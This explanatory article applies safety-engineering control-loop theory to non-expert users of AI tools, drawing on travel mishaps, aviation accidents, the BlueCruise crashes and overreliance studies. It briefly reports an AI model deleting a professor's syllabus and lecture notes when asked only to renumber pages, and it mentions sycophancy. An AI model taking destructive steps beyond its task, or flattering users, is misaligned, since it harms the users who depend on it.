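# How non-expert users' inaccurate mental models of AI tools lead to unsafe decisions

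## Mental models and control loops

A mental model is a person's internal picture of what a system does, how it works and where it fails. Everyone who uses an AI tool has one, even if it is sketchy, and relies on it when deciding whether to believe an answer, send a letter the tool drafted or give the tool access to an email account. Most of these people are non-expert users, meaning that nobody has trained them to operate the tool, though they may be experts in another field, such as medicine or law. When their model of the tool is wrong, a decision that is reasonable given what they believe can still harm them. Safety engineers encountered this problem in pilots and chemical plant operators long before chatbots existed, and much of the vocabulary they developed also applies to people using AI.

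In one case from August 2025, Mery Caldass, a Spanish influencer planning a holiday in Puerto Rico with her partner, Alejandro Cid, asked ChatGPT whether they needed a visa, and the answer was no. According to VisasNews, the couple then bought plane tickets, booked lodging and planned activities, confident that everything was in order. At check-in they learned that they could not board without an ESTA, the online authorisation that the United States requires of visitors who do not need a visa. Ata's *ChatGPT travel tip strands Spanish couple at airport, TikTok video goes viral* describes the video that followed, in which Caldass says through tears that she always does her research. The answer she received was correct, because Spanish citizens need no visa for Puerto Rico, a US territory, as the travel blog Your Mileage May Vary (2025) pointed out. But she wrongly took a "no" about visas to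 mean that she and Cid had all the papers they needed.

### Functional and structural models

The idea of a mental model comes from cognitive psychology, where it means the partial, changing and sometimes inaccurate representation a person uses to reason about a complicated system. Researchers in human-computer interaction adopted the idea to explain how people learn a system and why they misuse it, and researchers in system safety adopted it too. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) review this history in *From Use to Oversight* and explain why the concept matters for safety. A person's model of a system shapes what they expect it to do next and how they interpret what it does, and those expectations affect how much they trust it.

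Rismani and colleagues also use a distinction from Kulesza and colleagues' earlier work on music recommendation. A functional model covers how to use a system, while a structural model also covers how the system works. Someone with a functional model of a chatbot knows how to type a question, read the reply and rephrase the question if the reply doesn't help. Someone with a structural model also knows that the chatbot composes its reply by predicting which words are likely to come next, so a fluent reply is no sign that it consulted an official source.

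Research on adaptive cruise control, cited by Rismani and colleagues, suggests that the structural model is the safer one. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. Drivers who understood its operating logic were better able to override it when it behaved unsafely than drivers who knew only the controls. It is less clear whether the same holds for AI tools, and the experiment that Rismani and colleagues ran on a writing assistant gives some reason for doubt.

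A user can understand one aspect of a tool well and still misjudge another. Gero and colleagues studied people playing a collaborative game with an AI agent and concluded that a player's model of the agent had three components: how it behaves overall, what information it has on various topics, and how it behaves in a single output. Caldass had no trouble operating ChatGPT, and ChatGPT had the right fact about visas. Her model was wrong on the third component because she misjudged how much she could rely on one short reply to cover.

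### The control loop

Safety engineers use the control loop to explain how a wrong belief leads to an accident. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson argues that older safety engineering methods are now too narrow because they assume that accidents start when a component breaks or a person slips. Software does not wear out, but it can cause an accident while doing exactly what its developers intended, if that behaviour is unsafe where people use it. Human operators now spend much of their time supervising automation, and they often do the wrong thing because they are confused about what state the system is in. Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control.

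A control loop has a controller, which makes decisions, and a controlled process, which those decisions act on. The controller's decisions or commands are called control actions, and the information it receives about the process is called feedback. The controller chooses what to do using a set of beliefs called the process model. A human controller's process model is their mental model, while a machine's "beliefs" are values that its software stores and uses. Feedback updates the process model, a decision rule selects a control action that suits the model, and the action changes the process, which produces new feedback.

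The decision rule has access to the process only through the model, so a controller with an excellent rule will still act wrongly if its model is wrong. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method built on this view of safety, give the example of a controller that believes a car is in Park when it is in Reverse. Taking one's foot off the brake is correct in Park but dangerous in Reverse. A mismatch is a difference between a controller's process model and the actual state or behaviour of what it controls.

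A person using an AI tool fits the loop without much forcing. The user is the controller and the tool is the controlled process. The tool's answers, progress messages and finished files are the feedback. The user has six main control actions:

- **Asking** sets the tool a task or puts a question to it.
- **Accepting** puts the output to use, whether the user pastes a paragraph into a letter or buys a plane ticket on the strength of a reply.
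- **Editing** changes the output before use.
- **Checking** compares the output with something outside the tool, such as a government website.
- **Authorising** gives the tool permission to act, for instance to read a mailbox or delete files.
- **Stopping** halts the tool or withdraws a permission.

Rismani and colleagues measure the first three in their study of writing. Checking differs from the others in the list because it provides feedback more than it commands anything. It is included because the user decides whether to check, and not checking can be as dangerous as giving a bad command.

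Control loops can also be stacked. In an airliner, the flight crew controls the automation, which in turn controls the physical systems. An AI agent, a tool that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, occupies the same middle position between its user and the user's files. With a plain chatbot, the user carries out the steps personally, as Caldass did when she made the bookings. Leveson and Thomas warn that an arrow from crew to automation in a diagram of such a structure means only that the crew can send a command, not that the automation will carry it out. Likewise, an agent may not carry out an instruction that its user types.

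### Losses, hazards and unsafe control actions

The handbook defines a loss as damage to anything that the system's stakeholders value. Losses include injury, death, destroyed property, leaked secrets, ruined reputations and failed missions. A missed holiday is also a loss if the travellers consider it one.

A hazard precedes a loss. It is a system state that can lead to a loss in unfavourable conditions. Leveson and Thomas separate the two because designers control only part of what happens. The engineers of a nuclear plant cannot choose the wind direction or move the nearest city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so they treat the release as the hazard. In favourable conditions, a hazard may not lead to a lasting loss. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported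 that William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had asked Anthropic's AI model Claude to renumber pages, and that Claude deleted a year of his lecture notes and his current syllabus. Baude later recovered the files through Dropbox, an online storage service. Without that copy, he would have lost the year's notes permanently.

An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas list four ways this can happen and state that the list is provably complete. Their running example is an airliner's autobrake, which applies the wheel brakes automatically after landing. The table compares some of their autobrake cases with equivalents for someone using an AI tool.

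| How the action is unsafe | The autobrake | A person using an AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The crew has armed the autobrake, but it does not brake as the aircraft rolls down the runway | A traveller does not check the official entry rules when a chatbot's answer leaves out a required document |
| The controller gives it | The autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff | An office worker authorises an agent to delete a folder that holds the only copy of a contract |
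| The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The autobrake starts braking too long after touchdown | A user stops an agent after it has sent the wrong email to every customer |
| The action ends too soon or lasts too long | The autobrake stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed | A user leaves an agent's access to a bank account open after the task has ended |

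The fourth way applies only to actions that last for some time, such as braking or a standing permission, and not to a single click on "send". The second way also includes actions of the right kind but the wrong size or direction, such as braking too weakly or giving an AI agent access to a whole drive when the job needs one folder.

In these descriptions, whether an action is unsafe depends mostly on its context. An autobrake is meant to brake, and braking becomes unsafe only "during a normal takeoff". The handbook requires the context to describe the actual state of affairs, not what the controller believes about it. In the first row, the context is that the chatbot's answer leaves out a document. The traveller's belief that the answer was complete is a cause, which belongs to a separate stage of the analysis. This separation is useful because one unsafe action can have several causes.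 Another traveller might know that the answer could be incomplete but skip the check because the flight was about to sell out.

### An autobrake that does not brake

The first autobrake case in the table is also the handbook's clearest example of the effect of a false belief. It is a scenario an analyst might write, not a record of an actual crash.

The crew arms the autobrake and the aircraft touches down. The brake control unit also has an anti-skid function, which pulses the brakes when a wheel starts to skid. While anti-skid is operating, the wheel-speed signal may briefly fall to zero even though the aircraft is still moving. The unit's process model then shows the aircraft as stopped, so the autobrake does not command any braking. The hazard is that the aircraft slows too little after landing, and in bad conditions it will hit something.

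In this account, no part has failed. The signal gives the correct wheel speed, the anti-skid function works, and the decision rule is sensible for an aircraft that has stopped. Each part could pass a separate test, and a more reliable wheel sensor would change nothing. The fault is in inferring that the aircraft is not moving because its wheels are not turning. Caldass made a similar inference. "You need no visa" was correct, as the wheel signal was, but in both cases the controller used a true answer to a narrow question to settle a broader one.

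A process model can also go wrong because the feedback is false. OECD's *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* (2025) records that Mark Pollard, an Australian marketing strategist, missed a conference after ChatGPT gave him the wrong answer about whether he needed a visa. A more accurate chatbot would have saved Pollard's trip, whereas Caldass, who suffered a similar loss, needed a fuller answer or a better idea of what a short one leaves out.

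In other cases the feedback is late or does not exist. In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose brake pedals kept breaking, though the same pedals survived in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a halt. The simulator's software did not reproduce the dip, so pilots had no sign that they had stopped, and they pressed the pedals harder and longer than necessary. Leveson and Thomas recommend changing the software to add the missing cue, rather than the more obvious fixes of better pilots or stronger pedals.

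Two controllers in the same system can have false models at once. In 2012, a Tupolev airliner touched down softly in a crosswind in Moscow, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. The aircraft's automated system therefore did not register the landing, and it kept the thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust to slow an aircraft on the ground, from deploying. The pilots assumed that the reversers would deploy and called for high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment. The pilots' training and experience did not prevent the error, because they had learned from earlier landings to expect the reversers to work.

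A mental model can also start out accurate and go out of date. Leveson analyses the 2014 explosion at the Shell Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands, which happened while operators were warming up a reactor with a liquid called ethylbenzene. Operators and designers believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the plant's catalyst, which tests had once confirmed. The catalyst's composition then changed over the years, and nobody repeated the tests. The operators, who had no training in starting up the plant, took the alarms and pressure swings they saw to be normal for a startup. They thought the reactor was warming too slowly and added heat.

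## How AI tools for the public differ from software run by trained operators

Airlines and chemical companies choose the people who run their systems and train them on a particular aircraft or plant. People who start using a chatbot have usually just opened a website or installed an app. The table compares the two situations on five points that affect how accurate a user's mental model is likely to be.

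| | Automation in an airliner | A general-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Selection and training | Pilots hold a licence, qualify on the aircraft type and return to the simulator for regular checks | Anyone can sign up, without any training |
| Range of use | The manufacturer specifies the speeds, altitudes and conditions in which the crew may use it | Users can type any request, from a recipe to a question about chest pain |
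| Behaviour over time | It stays the same until a documented update | The company can change it at any time, and the same question can get two different answers on one day |
| Signs of failure | Many failures set off an alarm or visibly change how the aircraft flies | A wrong answer usually looks like a right one |
| Interface | Displays and alarms help the crew supervise the automation | The design makes it easy to ask a question and accept the answer |

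The last two rows largely determine whether a user with a wrong belief finds out. Rismani and colleagues draw the same contrast for AI writing assistants, whose failures can be subtle and seldom cause severe harm at once, and whose developers often try to make writing effortless rather than encourage users to take control. A pilot whose autopilot lets the speed drop can see this on the instruments, but a job applicant who sends a cover letter with a clumsy AI-written sentence may get no reply and will not know whether the sentence was the reason. Rismani and colleagues also cite a study by Jakesch and colleagues in which an assistant's suggestions swayed the opinions people expressed in argumentative writing. The writers may not have fully recognised that influence, so they had little reason to revise their beliefs about the tool.

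AI tools for the public also have a wider range of uses than software run by trained operators. A pilot needs an accurate model of what the automation does in a limited set of conditions, but a chatbot user who has found the tool reliable for recipes has learned little about how it handles tax law. The range widens further if the user lets the tool act on email or bank accounts.

### The designer's model, the operator's model and the actual system

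In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) distinguishes between the designer's model of a system, the operator's model, and the actual system. All three normally differ. Operators learn some things about the system from training and have to find out others for themselves.

Engineers form the designer's model before the system is built, so it describes ideal or average behavior. For example, a designer may assume that a valve closes in the average time, but real valves close slightly faster or slower because materials and manufacturing vary. The actual system therefore differs from the designer's model as soon as it is built, and the difference grows as the system ages and people modify it.

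Operators form their mental model of a system from formal training and from experience with the system as built. The training is normally based on the designer's model and so passes on the designer's mistakes, some of which operators can correct through experience. Companies always take time to update their procedures and training after a system changes, and until they do, operators can discover the change only by experimenting. Leveson concludes that operators must occasionally cross the limits of safe behaviour to learn where those limits now lie. People consider it part of the job when an operator departs from the procedure and turns out to be right, but they often blame an operator who turns out to be wrong, even if the operator's belief was reasonable given the information available.

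AI tools disrupt this arrangement, starting with the designer's model. Engineers who write conventional software work from requirements, which describe what the program should do. Leveson uses Jaffe's strict definition of completeness, which says that requirements are complete if they are sufficient to distinguish the desired program from any undesired one. Conventional software often fails this test too. Leveson traces nearly all the serious software-related accidents of the previous twenty years to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. In one case, an F-18 fighter was lost after entering an attitude that its engineers had assumed was impossible and had not programmed the software to handle.

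Once the engineers knew about that attitude, they could write a rule for it. Developers of a language model have no equivalent place to put a rule, because the model learned its behaviour from data. They can retrain it, give it instructions and test it, but a test shows only how it behaved on the questions they tried. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA to AI under the name PHASE and lists three properties that make AI systems harder to analyse: opacity, uncertainty about what the system is capable of, and the complexity of its outputs. It stresses that AI systems have these properties to very different degrees. An analyst can read the formula of a simple statistical model, but has no such formula for an image generator.

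A company that cannot fully specify how its AI tool behaves cannot write a complete training course for it. It can teach users about the weaknesses it knows of, but most users take no course. They build their mental model of the tool from their own experience, advertising, product names and what other people tell them.

AI tools for the public also change faster than industrial equipment such as a valve. A company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight without changing the chatbot's name or page. Suppose a user learns in spring that a tool often gets dates wrong. By autumn, an update may have fixed the dates and introduced some other weakness, so the user will be checking the wrong thing. An update that only improves the tool also leaves users with an outdated mental model, but they are then more likely to rely on the tool too little.

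Chatbot users can experiment more safely than plant operators can. They can test a chatbot with questions they already know the answers to, and a wrong answer does no harm. But people mostly ask about things they don't know, so they cannot recognise a mistake. When they take a wrong answer to be correct, they count it as another success for the tool.

### "Non-expert" depends on the tool

Expertise in a subject does not make someone an expert in an AI tool for that subject. Rismani and colleagues' *From Silos to Systems* analyses, among other systems, an early warning system under development in the Netherlands. It uses linear regression, a simple statistical method, to estimate how likely a premature baby is to develop late-onset sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. When the risk is high, it alerts clinicians so that they can start diagnostic tests, but the clinicians make the final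 decisions.

A neonatologist who receives such an alert may know a great deal about sepsis but may not know how often the system raises false alarms, which kinds of patients were rare in its data, or whether the absence of an alert should reassure her. If nobody has trained her on these points, she is a non-expert user of the tool. The data scientist who built it could answer all three questions, although he could not treat the baby.

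Her medical knowledge still helps, because she can compare an alert with the patient in front of her better than a parent could. But the developers want the system to warn clinicians before they suspect anything, so the baby may look well when an alert arrives. The doctor then has to decide how much to trust the tool when her expertise is least useful for checking it. A hospital could probably close much of this gap with training, since linear regression is simple enough to explain, though this would be harder with a chatbot.

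### Driver assistance as a middle case

Driver assistance falls between the two columns of the table. A failure can kill people within seconds, as in aviation, but the operators are ordinary drivers. With partial automation, which engineers call Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. Drivers have passed a driving test, but they haven't been tested on the automation.

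Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that users of Ford's version, BlueCruise, had driven a billion miles hands-free by autumn 2026. The hands-free mode has a specified range of use, because Ford limits it to highways that it has approved and mapped in detail. A camera on the steering column monitors the driver's eyes, so the interface is partly for oversight.

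Many owners nevertheless overestimate what such systems can do. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, surveyed regular users of three systems, none of which is self-driving. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports that 53 per cent of people using General Motors' Super Cruise were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42 per cent for Tesla's Autopilot and 12 per cent for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Inexperience is a poor explanation, since the respondents used the systems regularly. The paper on the survey, *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, concludes that system design appears to contribute to what users believe, but adds that the three groups of owners also differ from one another. Some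 of the gap between 53 and 12 per cent may therefore reflect who buys which car.

A product's name can affect what people think is safe, even if they have never used the product. InsideEVs' *IIHS* describes another of the institute's studies, in which researchers told people the names of driver assistance systems but not who made them. For Autopilot, 48 per cent thought it would be safe to drive with their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 per cent for ProPILOT Assist and 27 per cent for Super Cruise. Six per cent thought it would be safe to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3 per cent for the other systems.

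Super Cruise produced the lowest figure among people who knew only its name and the highest among people who owned it. The results aren't directly comparable because the researchers asked the two groups different questions, but the reversal suggests that a name matters less once someone has used the product. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving on some roads, whereas the version of Autopilot that IIHS studied required hands on the wheel. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes this difference and also reports that the Ford and Nissan systems stay on when the driver steers a little within the lane, while the General Motors and Tesla systems stop centring the car. A driver who has to switch the steering support back on after each correction may learn not to steer.

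### The San Antonio crash

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the middle lane of a highway in San Antonio, Texas. The Honda's driver died. In March 2026, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings on this crash and a second BlueCruise crash, in Philadelphia. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) records in unusual detail what a driver and an automated system did in the seconds before a collision.

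The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph where the limit was 70. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. The Ford's driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. The system had alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash, and again 8 seconds before. In the last 5 seconds he looked at the screen three times, for 1 to 1.6 seconds each, and at the road three times, for no more than 0.4 seconds. Neither he nor the car braked or steered away. He told police that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all".

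The monitoring camera gave no alert during those 5 seconds because it classified him as attentive. It warned drivers only after they had looked away for 5 continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. The monitor was good by industry standards. IIHS wants a car to begin warning an inattentive driver within 10 seconds and to step up its response within 20. According to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, both Ford systems it rated met all its requirements for attention reminders. A driver could avoid a warning without seeing what was ahead, and the lack of alerts may have reassured him.

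The NTSB concluded that the driver was distracted and relied too much on the automation. It ruled out inexperience, noting that he had bought the car new, had driven it more than 11,000 miles and had shown that he knew the system when he spoke to Ford after the crash. But the board never interviewed him, and the owner's manual left out at least one of the system's limits, though it did warn that cruise control was not a system for avoiding crashes. Ford designed the adaptive cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow down for a stationary vehicle, meaning one that the sensors had never detected moving. Ford made this choice because sensors sometimes mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and braking suddenly for a bridge is also dangerous.

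The car also had automatic emergency braking, a separate system that can respond to stationary vehicles at any speed. Ford told the board that in conditions like those in San Antonio, at night and at highway speed, it would not expect this system to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake. The driver was therefore the only remaining protection.

He could easily have learned otherwise from ordinary use. Below 65 mph the cruise control does respond to stationary vehicles, and at any speed it slows for a slower car ahead. A driver who has seen the car brake hundreds of times may reasonably infer that it brakes for other cars. That belief is wrong only in a rare combination of circumstances, and testing it in those circumstances would mean crashing at 75 mph. The San Antonio crash also fits the board's more general point that people update their mental model of such a system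 as they use it, and may learn that certain situations, such as a straight road with little traffic, do not need their attention.

The evidence does not establish that this driver held that belief. He might have known the limit and looked at the map anyway. The Philadelphia crash, a week later, is an even less clear example of a wrong mental model. That driver was impaired by alcohol, probably using her phone, and travelling at about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. Two people died. She was later charged with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported at the end of March 2026 that the case had no trial date.

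Ford's response shows how an engineer can examine the same crash and find no fault. A company spokesperson told CNN, in a story carried by KTVZ, that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". Under the older view that Leveson rejects, this finding would clear the system because no part had broken. The board nevertheless recommended that Ford's monitor add up short distractions over time and that drivers be unable to turn off emergency braking while using BlueCruise. It said that expecting drivers to understand the system's limits while also judging the risks of speeding was "not an effective safety strategy".

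The board can only recommend changes, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall. NHTSA opened an investigation of BlueCruise in April 2024 and later upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a step required before any recall decision. The analysis covers 129,222 vehicles, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates probe into Ford’s BlueCruise following fatal crashes*.

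### Trained pilots also misread automation

Training is not enough to give people an accurate mental model of automation. Confusion about automation caused two well-known airline accidents, even though the pilots were trained.

In December 1995, the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 was approaching Cali, Colombia, at night, through a valley with mountains on both sides. The pilots wanted to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo. Their chart identified it by the letter R, so they entered R into the flight management computer. In the computer's database, R meant Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards it. By the time the pilots noticed and tried to turn back, they had descended below the mountain tops. The crash killed 159 of the 163 people on board.

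In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot switched off, and the flight control software changed to a mode that no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft, that is, raising the nose so far that the wings lost lift. One co-pilot pulled the nose up and largely kept it there. The aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. A stall warning had sounded for almost a minute, but it stopped while the aircraft was still deep in the stall, because the software ignored the readings that triggered it once the measured speed became very low. The warning came back when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action. *Engineering for Humans* (France and Thomas, 2017) uses scenarios from this accident to demonstrate an extension of STPA that helps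 analysts understand why an unsafe action can seem appropriate to the person taking it.

Training could have removed some of the confusion on Flight 447. French investigators found that the co-pilots had never practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, and an airline can add that exercise to its simulator sessions. Pilots are harder to train for a warning that stops as the danger gets worse, or for a chart and a database that use the same letter for two different beacons, because someone first has to realise that these things can happen. In Leveson's terms, training can bring the operator's model closer to the designer's, but it cannot correct an error that the designer has not noticed.

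Training can also teach people a safe response that doesn't require them to understand the situation. Leveson describes operators who learn to sound an evacuation alarm whenever an indicator reaches a certain level, and aircraft carriers where even the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing. A similar rule could help chatbot users. If Mery Caldass had always checked official entry rules before flying, she would have caught her mistake about Puerto Rico regardless of what she believed about ChatGPT.

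Such rules work only if the action they require is safe in its surroundings. Aircraft carriers usually operate where there is little other traffic. But at a busy city airport, pilots who aborted a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Similarly, drivers who braked hard at every doubtful shape on a highway would cause collisions.

Aviation has another advantage that has little to do with individual pilots' skill. Investigators study accidents using flight recorders, and manufacturers and airlines can then correct the aircraft, charts and training. This process brings the designer's model closer to the actual system. The NTSB found that the equivalent process for partly automated cars was weak. No federal rule required the cars to record what the automation was doing, and in San Antonio the main BlueCruise module saved nothing about the crash. The data that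 Ford's cars sent to the company did not include whether the airbags had gone off. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum.

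## How users come to misjudge what an AI tool can do

People who use AI tools don't get the training that pilots get, so they judge the tools by what humans can do, by the tone of the answers, by how others present the tools and by their own experience. Any of these can mislead them. Much of the experimental evidence comes from studies of models that are now several generations old.

### Expecting human patterns of skill

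Someone who can solve a calculus problem can almost certainly add up a bill, so a user who watches a chatbot solve the problem is likely to trust it with the bill. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind such inferences the human generalization function. It describes how seeing a model's answer to one question changes a person's belief about whether the model would answer another correctly.

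To measure it, the researchers recruited people online and asked how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed each person how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, many of them in exam subjects such as law and mathematics, and the survey produced 18,972 examples. People seldom changed their estimates when the questions were paired at random, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change them. They later used BERT to simulate human judgements on a larger scale.

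Some of the inferences people made were badly wrong. Llama-2, a model Meta released in 2023, correctly worked out a quantity in economics but failed at basic arithmetic. It also tracked the players correctly in one football puzzle but not in another with very similar wording. In both cases, people who had seen the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

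The researchers then scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched their performance. The score for a single question is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's belief, from 0 to 1, that it will answer correctly, and α is how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. Confidence raises the score when the model is right, and doubt raises it when the model is wrong. If a mistake costs α times what a correct answer is worth, it makes sense to use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). That threshold is 50 per cent when α is 1 and 99 per cent when α is 99.

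GPT-4 had the best average score of the eight models at the 50 per cent threshold, 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the worst at the 99 per cent threshold, 0.379. Alpaca, a far smaller model, scored 0.392 at the higher threshold. GPT-4 could answer more questions, but its successes made people too confident that it would also answer the ones it failed. The difference at the higher threshold is small and depends on how well BERT imitates human judgement, and all eight models are now outdated.

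However, the reasoning behind the result does not depend on those models. Vafa and colleagues imagine two tools that never make a mistake in arithmetic. Tool A can do only arithmetic, while Tool B can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user may rely on Tool A only for arithmetic but on Tool B for all mathematics. That user would get more wrong answers from Tool B, even though it is at least as good as Tool A on every question.

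Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, compared people's expectations of ChatGPT 3.5 with its measured performance on 414 school mathematics problems. It solved 82 per cent, while people solved 67 per cent on average, and its accuracy was about the same on problems that people found hard as on the rest. Yet the 911 people asked to predict its results became less confident as problems got harder for humans. Their confidence fell about half as steeply as that of another group, who were predicting a human's results. The people predicting ChatGPT's results also lost more confidence after seeing it fail an easy problem than after seeing it fail a hard one, though the easy failure was no more informative.

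How hard a task is for people is sometimes a good guide to how well a model will do it, though. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether language models can predict the results of scientific experiments, and human experts rated how difficult and how feasible each prediction was. Models did better on the predictions that the experts thought easier. Experts may therefore have a useful sense of where a model will fail in their own field, at least for some kinds of task.

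People also expect a tool that is good at one thing to be good at others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. People also use human behavior as a guide to what a model will choose. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted GPT-4o's choices in a series of decision problems, and on average their predictions were substantially closer to human subjects' choices than to GPT-4o's.

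How this applies to the models of late 2026 is less clear. They fail less often at school mathematics, so a user who expects them to succeed will more often be right. But the remaining failures may be harder to foresee. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites an earlier study that found people's predictions became less reliable as AI systems became more capable.

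### Confident wording

Listeners can often tell from someone's wording how sure they are. "I think it's Tarawa" gives them more reason to check the answer than "It's definitely Tarawa." Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested whether the same is true of language models.

Researchers gave three models from 2024 a set of 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages, using prompts that led the models to include a phrase expressing certainty or doubt. Of the answers that expressed complete or almost complete certainty, about 15 per cent were wrong for GPT-4o, and 39 and 49 per cent for two versions of Llama 3.1. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when its wording was confident. The Llama models' confident answers were about as accurate as their hesitant ones, so readers could not use the wording to judge which answers were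 more likely to be right.

In a separate experiment, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual people each for French, German and Japanese, and tested each person in that language and in English. Participants saw hard geography questions with only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. The table combines the two experiments.

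| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often people relied on a confident opening | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Share of GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated share of confident answers that are wrong and that people rely on anyway | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The last row is the product of the other two. It assumes that people would treat exam answers as they treated geography answers, and it covers only confidently worded answers. GPT-4o used hesitant wording in 59 per cent of its Japanese answers, so Japanese readers see a smaller share of confident mistakes than the table might suggest. But the hesitant wording protected readers less, because the same people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. A company that tuned its chatbot's phrasing on English speakers could therefore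 misjudge how that phrasing affects people using other languages.

Rathi and colleagues note that models rarely express confidence or doubt unless prompted to, and that people tend to rely on a plain statement even more than on an emphatic one. A chatbot can therefore lead people to trust it too much without using words like "definitely".

Mark Steyvers and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, compared readers' confidence in a language model's answers with the model's own. A model assigns probabilities to its possible answers, which give a measure of its confidence, but readers normally can't see them. Steyvers uses the term "calibration gap" for the difference between what models know and what people think the models know. For example, a model might give its answer a probability of 60 per cent, while someone reading that answer in a fluent paragraph is 90 per cent sure it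 is right. There is also a discrimination gap, which is the difference between how well models and people can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The team found that people generally overestimate how accurate the models' answers are (UC Irvine, 2025).

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) showed that uncertain language in an explanation changes how confident readers are. The researchers then simulated a simple remedy, in which the wording is hesitant when the model's confidence is below a lower threshold, confident when it is above an upper one, and intermediate in between. To do this, they kept only the reader responses in which the wording happened to suit the model's confidence and discarded the rest. The remedy also depends on how good the model's confidence score is, since a model that is confidently wrong would still produce a confident explanation.

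Other features of an answer can have a similar effect. *General Scales* reports that longer explanations made users more confident, whether or not the explanations were accurate. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025), by Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, reviews research on why people rely too much on language models. The reasons it lists include citations, a structured layout and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. Sycophancy is a particular problem when someone tests a chatbot by telling it what they already believe, because they may take its agreement as independent confirmation.

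### Names, descriptions and human-like design

Many users form an opinion of an AI tool before they use it. Critics have long warned that describing AI in human terms makes people expect too much of it. Experiments only partly support this claim.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 470 adults without specialist knowledge of AI. Participants watched either no video or one video, under five minutes long, that described language models as machines, tools or companions. They then rated how far language models possess 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things, on a scale from 1 to 7. People who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. Their ratings of cognitive and emotional capacities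 were each about half a point higher, but all groups gave low ratings for the capacity to get tired.

Yet the companion video did not make people trust the models' answers more. Trust was highest among those who had watched the tool video, at 4.77 out of 7, compared with 4.31 for the companion video. In a second experiment nine months later, 604 people answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious system called Theta. They gave the same answer as Theta about 75 per cent of the time, with little difference between the videos. When Theta's reply contradicted itself, agreement fell from 85 to 62 per cent on average, and from 87 to 57 per cent among people who had watched the machine video. That video may have made them more alert to contradictions, but this would not help them spot a wrong answer that is coherent. Participants followed Theta's wrong answers at least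 as often as its correct ones.

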